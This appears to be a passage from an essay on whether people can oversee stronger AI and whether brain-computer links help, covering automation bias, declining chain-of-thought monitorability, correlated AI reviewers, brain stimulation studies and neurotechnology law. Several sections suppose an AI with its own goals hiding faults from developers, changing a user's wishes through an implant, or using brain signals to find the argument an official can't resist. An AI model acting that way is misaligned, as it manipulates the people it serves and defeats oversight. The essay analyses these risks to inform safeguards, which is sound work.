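A very good AI gives people little practice at catching its mistakes. Suppose someone reviews 100 decisions a week. If the AI is wrong once in 100 decisions, the reviewer encounters about one mistake a week. If it is wrong once in 10,000, they encounter about one every two years, and may no longer recognize it. Airlines deal with a similar problem by having pilots practice rare emergencies in simulators. An organization could do the same by adding known mistakes to the decisions being reviewed, as long as somebody can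 still write convincing ones.

AI can also make people more skilled. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes research from 2025 in which people learned chess concepts that a machine had developed and that weren't found in human games. They could then use the concepts without the machine. Whether people gain or lose skill seems to depend on whether the AI teaches them or does the work for them, and employers with tight deadlines will usually prefer that it does the work.

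### Keeping the authority and losing the influence

People as a whole could still lose control even if each person in an organization avoided these mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions that no longer need people may serve them less, and that this could happen without any one transformative advance in AI.

Suppose that a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's work. If a tenth of workers go on strike for a year, it loses about 8 percent of its revenue and has a strong reason to negotiate. Now suppose that AI does most of the work, companies pay most of the taxes, and taxes on people's work provide only 5 percent of revenue. The government then loses only half a percent of its revenue from the same strike. The workers still have the formal authority that comes with the rights to vote and strike, but they have lost much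 of what made officials listen to them.

Many people already have influence without doing paid work. Retired people, for example, often get generous treatment because they vote. This is a good reason to think that elections would still matter, but voters can only punish a bad decision if they find out about it and have somebody else to vote for. If all the parties rely on similar AI systems to write their policies, electing a new government may not change policy much.

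*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI will progress without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is doubtful because people who are losing their incomes may sabotage data centers or vote to restrict AI, and they have the most power to do so early on. The scenarios are therefore more useful as a warning than as a forecast. Timing also matters, because the influence people could use to protect themselves this year may be gone in ten years.

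### Which of these problems a faster link would fix

A brain link could probably help guard against lapses in attention. A passive BCI might detect that a radiologist had become drowsy and set aside the last twenty images for another look. It might also hold back an AI's next action until the person responsible was paying attention again. Both safeguards would be useful, and scalp electrodes might be enough for them. A faster link could also let a person stop an AI slightly sooner after noticing a problem.

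A brain-computer link would do much less about automation bias. The radiologists who accepted bad suggestions already had the information they needed, and getting it sooner would not have made them trust themselves more. If the suggestion had arrived as a thought, they might have had no chance to form their own view first. An always-on link would also give people fewer chances to practice without help. A faster worker might keep some bargaining power for a while, but not once employers no longer needed workers.

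The hardest problem for people is judging work they can't understand. Overseers have relied partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that AI models write down as they work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December 2 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that this and other aids to oversight are weakening. The institute found that recent models can solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier ones could without writing out any steps (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of the changes came "faster than we anticipated".

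Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that OpenAI models with better basic training, which predict text more accurately, can also reason better without writing anything down. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

A faster link can't deliver reasoning that the AI hasn't written. In principle, it could carry signals from inside the model, but researchers would first have to translate them into ideas a person can follow. If they learned to do that, people could read the translation on a screen without a link. Until then, a linked person judging an AI's answer is in much the same position as an unlinked one, and the quality of their one-bit veto depends on what else they know about the answer.

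### Governing an expert one can't match

People often direct experts whose work they don't understand. A patient can't check a surgeon's technique, and few ministers could design a bridge, but they can rely on incentives, records and rival advisers. People might manage AI in the same way. This is the best reply to the worry that human judgment becomes useless once the AI is stronger. None of these methods requires the person to be as clever as the expert, although each has other requirements.

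Incentives work on an electrician because they could lose their license over dangerous wiring. That requires someone to find the fault eventually and trace it to the electrician, who also has to care about the penalty. A developer can retrain or withdraw a bad AI model, but a model with aims of its own might respond to that threat by hiding its faults. Giving incentives to the company that supplies the model is probably easier, for example by making it pay for the damage. But even that does little if the damage is more than any company could pay for.

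Records let an outsider reconstruct what happened, provided the expert didn't write them to mislead and somebody can read them. A log of an AI's actions can show that it moved money or deleted a file, even if the model's reasons are missing. But the reasons often matter. A bank might refuse a loan because it noticed a real risk or because it dislikes the applicant's neighborhood, and the refusal would look the same in the log. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability.

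Rival advisers can catch each other's mistakes, but only if they don't make the same ones. If each of two advisers misses a serious fault with probability p, the chance that both miss it is

p² + r × p × (1 − p),

where r is the correlation between their misses. Suppose p is 10 percent. If the advisers are independent, both miss the fault 1 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss it 5.5 percent of the time, and if they are copies of the same model, the second adviser adds nothing. Advisers also have to be unable to gain by agreeing with each other.

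People may still have a useful role alongside a stronger AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that included both were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and machines tended to make different errors. These mixed groups did better than human-AI teams do on average, perhaps because combining many opinions doesn't require any one person to know when to overrule the AI. Their advantage may not last if AI gets much better, as Shoresh and Loewenstein's unequal chess teams suggest.

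Their experiment also gives some support to the idea of governing without expertise. The manager that learned which partner to trust beat one that was far better at chess. It learned this from the results of a great many games, each of which ended in a clear win or a draw. A person could learn when to trust an AI's weather forecasts in the same way, because they find out the next day whether it rained, but they couldn't do this for advice about a treaty that a country signs once.

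*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of people supervising work that they couldn't practically repeat. AI agents collected 15,495 records, decided which papers to include and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves at each main stage, and had a model from a different company recheck 30 at each stage. That model agreed with 90 percent of the decisions made from abstracts and 83 percent of those made from full papers, and found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

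That arrangement is sensible, and the researchers are open about its limits. Their own checks were small, models from different companies may make similar errors, and a sample of 30 papers can easily miss rare errors.

The three researchers had done the 2024 analysis with far less automation, so they knew what a badly extracted number looks like and could compare the new result with one they trusted. A researcher who has only used the automated version would need to learn to recognize such errors some other way, perhaps by doing a few analyses by hand purely for practice.

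## Who else could act through the interface

Records, rival advisers and regular practice can help people supervise an AI that is better than they are, as long as their judgment is their own. A link that writes to the brain could change that judgment directly, and the closer kinds of merger need such a link. Whether a merged person would really decide therefore depends partly on how stimulation can affect people's wishes and on who controls it.

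### Urges and intentions from an electrode

Before removing brain tissue to treat epilepsy, surgeons often stimulate it to learn what it does. Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, used this procedure to study the supplementary motor area, a region on the inner surface of each half of the brain that helps prepare movements. They stimulated 299 sites in 13 patients and got a response at 129, most often a movement. At 15 sites, in four patients, stimulation produced an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen.

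At one site, a current of 4 milliamps gave a woman an urge to move her right leg inward. At 5 milliamps, her right shoulder rotated instead. So the urge was not always a weaker form of the movement that a stronger current would cause.

Such urges seem to be rare. Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex*, reviewed 452 stimulations in and around the same region in 38 patients and found only two that produced an urge without a movement. That is 0.4 percent of stimulations, compared with 5 percent of sites in the 1991 study. Fried and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had missed the urges because they often occur only at currents just below those that cause movement, and because patients may not think to mention them. But the doctors in the 2018 study asked patients to describe anything they noticed,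 so unreported urges probably don't explain the whole difference.

*Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009) describes seven patients whose brains were stimulated while they were awake during surgery. According to the British Psychological Society, three received stimulation of the parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, and four of the premotor cortex, farther forward. Stimulating the right lower parietal cortex made patients want to move their left hand, arm or foot, and stimulating the left made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had actually moved, although sensors detected no muscle activity. Patients who received premotor stimulation moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied having done so.

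Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, reports that the parietal patients used words such as "will" and "desire" unprompted. One said "I felt a desire to lick my lips", and after a stronger current, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" The urges in the 1991 study had felt more as if they were imposed from outside. A patient might distrust an urge that felt imposed, but would have no obvious reason to distrust a desire that felt like their own.

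People might still be able to tell an induced intention from a real one if they tried. *Free will debates* objects that nobody tested whether the patients could. Surgeons could test this by stimulating on a random half of occasions and asking each time whether the wish was the patient's own. The evidence so far is that a few people, during surgery, described an induced intention as something they wanted for a moment. The intentions were about simple movements, and nobody acted on them.

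### From a mood to a particular decision

Stimulation can change how people feel for much longer than that. In 2021 doctors in San Francisco reported treating one person's severe depression with a closed-loop implant. They first used temporary electrodes for several days to find a pattern of brain activity that accompanied the symptoms and a place where stimulation relieved them. The permanent implant then stimulated that place whenever it detected the pattern. The symptoms eased quickly, and the improvement lasted.

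Such an implant already detects a state of mind and then changes it, the two things a manipulative AI would need to do, though it does them crudely. But the evidence that it works is thin. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, a review from January 2025, found only five studies of closed-loop implants for psychiatric illness, none with more than five participants. A larger trial for depression was still running in December 2025, according to *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*. In its last stage, patients will try both closed-loop and fixed stimulation without knowing which they are getting, which should help show whether responding to the brain signal adds any benefit.

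Fixed stimulation has had mixed results. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* describes a trial in which half of the 26 patients responded and 35 percent recovered from their depression, but these figures come from a phase in which everyone knew the stimulator was on. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* reports that researchers stopped two larger trials early because patients with active stimulation were not doing significantly better than the control groups.

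*Superintelligence, Superintimate* argues that the step from stabilizing a patient's mood to "nudging" them "has no practical obstacles". This seems too strong. Even with a willing patient and months to adjust the settings, doctors often fail to lift a depression, and that is a much broader target than a particular choice. An AI might search the settings faster than doctors can, but it would still have to wait for each patient's mood to respond.

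Implanting a specific belief is much further off. The contacts in the 1991 study were 2.4 millimeters across, so each covered about 4.5 square millimeters of cortex, or about 360,000 neurons at roughly 80,000 per square millimeter. A current on that scale can't pick out the cells involved in a particular belief, such as that an AI should approve 80 percent of building permits. Finer electrodes would help, but nobody knows which cells those are, and they probably differ from person to person.

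A device might not need to write beliefs if it could make some options feel better than others. In 2009 Hsing-Chen Tsai and colleagues found that activating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to make the animals prefer the place where it happened. Suppose that an implant could do something similar whenever its user considered option A. In the formula that developers use to model preferences, this would add a small bonus b to A's score:

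P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + b)).

If the person is undecided and b is 0.2, the chance of choosing A rises from 50 to 55 percent. Over 20 such decisions, they would choose A about 11 times instead of 10, a difference nobody would notice. Over 1,000 decisions, they would choose it about 550 times instead of 500. Chance alone typically moves that total by about 16, so an auditor with complete records could become suspicious even if the user had felt nothing odd. No existing implant can bias a person's opinions this way, but doing so would require much less precision than writing a belief.

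### An AI with other goals

An AI whose goals differ from its user's has a reason to avoid being overridden, and it could do so by changing what the user wants. Through a screen, it can only present words and images, which the user can ignore or show to a friend. Write access to the user's brain would let it change what they want directly, without having to persuade them. For example, a minister might have an implant that curbs impulsive behavior. During a border dispute, an AI that gained control of the implant could make the minister more willing to retaliate, and the minister might experience this as resolve.

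The obvious precaution is to build devices that only read brain activity. If a device can't stimulate the brain, whoever controls its software can't make the user angry by passing a current through an electrode. The hardware itself has to be incapable of stimulation, because many electrodes can both record and stimulate, and an intruder or a software update could change a setting that turns stimulation off.

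Read-only devices would still allow a faster channel and most kinds of shared control, but not the two closer kinds of merger, which both require sending signals into the brain. The safest link is therefore the least like a merger, and it would not give Musk the close union that was supposed to make the AI part of the person.

### What a read-only link still reveals

Recording brain activity can help an AI persuade someone by ordinary means. Someone who listens to an argument and says no gives the speaker one bit of information. A brain link might also show when the listener's attention wandered, which sentence annoyed them and whether they hesitated before refusing.

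Suppose that an AI has 64 possible arguments for giving it more permits, only one of which would convince the city official. If it tried them one at a time, it would need about 32 attempts on average, and she would probably realize that it was working on her. But if her reactions to a passing remark reliably showed which half of the remaining arguments contained the right one, it would need only

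log₂64 = 6

remarks. She would then hear a single argument that happened to address exactly what she cared about. Real brain signals are much noisier than this, but the AI would have months to collect them.

*Superintelligence, Superintimate* cites a definition of manipulation by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum that fits this case well. Under it, one party manipulates another by exploiting an informational advantage that the other can't detect or resist. The official doesn't know what her brain has revealed, so she can't correct for it. The AI would also learn through the link whether its persuasion had worked, even if she told no one that she had changed her mind.

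One proposed safeguard is to let commercial devices record only from areas that produce movement, unless the user agrees to more. The essay argues that a patient's private thoughts, which it places in other regions, then "remain untouched". That is a little too optimistic, because the decoder that picked up people's silent counting was recording from the motor cortex. A better safeguard is to decode the signals on the implant or a nearby hub and send out only the finished command. An AI that receives the words "book a table" learns far less than it would from the recording.

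However, an AI clever enough to exploit faint brain signals could probably also learn a great deal from what people type, how long they pause and what they do. Refusing a brain link would deny such an AI some evidence but would not protect anyone from it.

### The companies and the intruders

People could also misuse the interface, whatever the AI's goals. The manufacturer has the most direct access because it writes the decoder and sends the updates. Under shared control, an update could raise the AI's share of each movement from 20 to 60 percent without new surgery. The user might notice only that the cursor had become more accurate. A company could do this with the good intention of helping its customers make fewer mistakes.

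Companies may also have a commercial motive to influence users through the interface. The social theorist Shoshana Zuboff argues that internet companies first collected data to improve their services, then sold predictions based on it, and eventually used it to shape behavior. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* suggests that neural data could follow the same path. The essay proposes that an independent trustee hold the recordings on patients' behalf. This might stop a company from selling them, but it would not limit what the company's own software does with a live signal.

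The provider of the AI may be a different company, and it decides how the model fills in whatever the user leaves out. When someone asks an agent to book a table near the theater, 16 restaurants might fit the request. If the provider earns a commission from one of them, the agent could choose it every time, and the user would still get the dinner they asked for. In Neuralink's demonstration, Musk controlled both the company that made the implant and the one that made the agent, so a user who distrusted the agent would have been relying on another of his companies to stop it.

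Intruders are a threat because many implants use wireless connections and receive software updates. Researchers call the takeover of a brain implant "brainjacking". An attacker might steal recordings or change the stimulation, and regulators increasingly treat this as a patient safety issue. Sensible defenses include accepting only updates that the device can verify, setting physical limits on the current, and giving the user a way to turn the implant off without its software. The manufacturer could still control an implant that is well defended against outsiders.

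### Whether implants could make a dictatorship permanent

A government could order any of these companies to cooperate. Both the United States and China already treat brain-computer interfaces as having military uses. Jack Rafferty argued in 2020, and again in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, that the technology could make totalitarian rule last indefinitely.

Dictatorships usually end because of a coup, an uprising or a foreign army. In Rafferty's argument, a state that could read its citizens' brains would find dissenters before they acted, and one that could also stimulate them could punish disloyal thoughts or prevent the anger behind them. Nuclear weapons would deter invasion. Democracies would still occasionally collapse, as they do now, but the dictatorships that replaced them never would. If democracies fall with probability d per century and dictatorships become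 democratic with probability r, the share of countries that are democracies eventually settles at

r / (r + d).

With d at 10 percent and r at 30 percent, three quarters of countries are democracies in the long run. If r falls to zero, that share slowly declines to zero too, however small d is. So the argument doesn't depend on a world government or a sudden global coup.

Rafferty estimated the risk over the next hundred years by multiplying five deliberately cautious guesses: that the technology is developed and becomes popular (70%), that some states use it to control their people (30%), that totalitarianism spreads worldwide (5%), that it reaches everyone (90%), and that it lasts (90%). The result is 0.85%. A less cautious set of guesses gives 5.4%. The guess about worldwide spread matters most and has the least support. If it were 0.5% instead of 5%, the first result would fall below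 0.1%.

Controlling many people through brain interfaces would be difficult in practice. Precise stimulation currently requires surgery. In Rafferty's scenario, a state controls roughly a fifth of its population, which would be 10 million people in a country of 50 million. Operating on that many people at a rate of 1,000 a day would take about 27 years. A detector for disloyalty might also have to be calibrated separately for each person, and people would have good reason to mislead it. A police state can already learn most of what it wants to know from phones and cameras.

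But a dictator might not need to implant the whole population. Many coups come from inside the regime, and a few thousand generals and officials could have operations within a week at the same rate. A dictator who required an implant for promotion wouldn't have to force anyone. Implanting only this group seems more plausible, although ordinary citizens could still revolt.

The formula also assumes that d stays above zero. Free countries could use the technology to protect themselves, for example by having soldiers swear to uphold the constitution while an openly inspected device checked their sincerity. Very capable AI will probably arrive long before anyone can reliably control a human mind, because AI development doesn't depend on brain surgery. The argument is therefore weak as a forecast for coming centuries, but it shows a real problem with "human control" as a goal. Rafferty's dictatorship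 would meet that goal, since humans are firmly in control, even though almost none of those humans have implants.

### What the law protects

The broadest international text is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2025. It covers devices from design to disposal and aims to safeguard "mental integrity" and "cognitive liberty", roughly the freedom to keep one's thoughts one's own. According to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, it also warns about products that can influence behavior or foster dependency, so it deals with decisions as well as data. But it isn't legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. Governments and companies should consider it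 but can't be sued for ignoring it.

Zhao and Lin describe three sets of guidelines that China has issued. The first, from 2024, lists principles for research on brain-computer interfaces, including autonomy, privacy and fairness. The second, from July 2025, covers medical research with neurotechnology, including research that changes brain activity. The third, from January 2026, covers how ethics committees should review clinical studies of the interfaces. Because all three are about research, they could prevent a badly designed trial but are less useful for a healthy customer whose implant works exactly as the company intended.

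Most binding laws on neurotechnology protect data. Colorado and California amended their privacy laws in 2024 to treat neural data as sensitive information, and Montana and Connecticut passed protections in 2025. The MIND Act, proposed in the US Senate in September 2025, would have the Federal Trade Commission study how to regulate such data. These laws may limit what a company can collect or sell. But a company that complied with all of them and had the official's consent to use her recordings could still use those recordings to find the argument she couldn't resist.

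Chile went further in 2021 with a constitutional amendment that protects brain activity as well as the information derived from it. A court could reasonably read this as forbidding unwanted stimulation. It is less clear whether the amendment would cover persuasion, which, like any conversation, also changes brain activity.

Medical regulators protect patients' decisions indirectly. According to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to specify which parts of a learning algorithm may change on their own and which need new authorization. The essay also proposes limits on voltage, frequency and pulse width, with a clinical review whenever a device would exceed them. These limits would make the crudest interference harder, but they wouldn't stop a device from steering a patient toward one option with stimulation well within the approved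 range.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to protecting people's decisions. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that uses subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior, where this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The act's preamble mentions brain-computer interfaces as something that could make such manipulation easier.

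The ban would be hard to apply to the official, because she would tell a court that she had made up her own mind. To show otherwise, a regulator would have to find out what she would have approved if the AI had been given a different aim. The company could test this by giving the same model different aims and running it with many users. An outsider could run that test only if the law gave them access to the model and its records, and a right to privacy doesn't provide that access.
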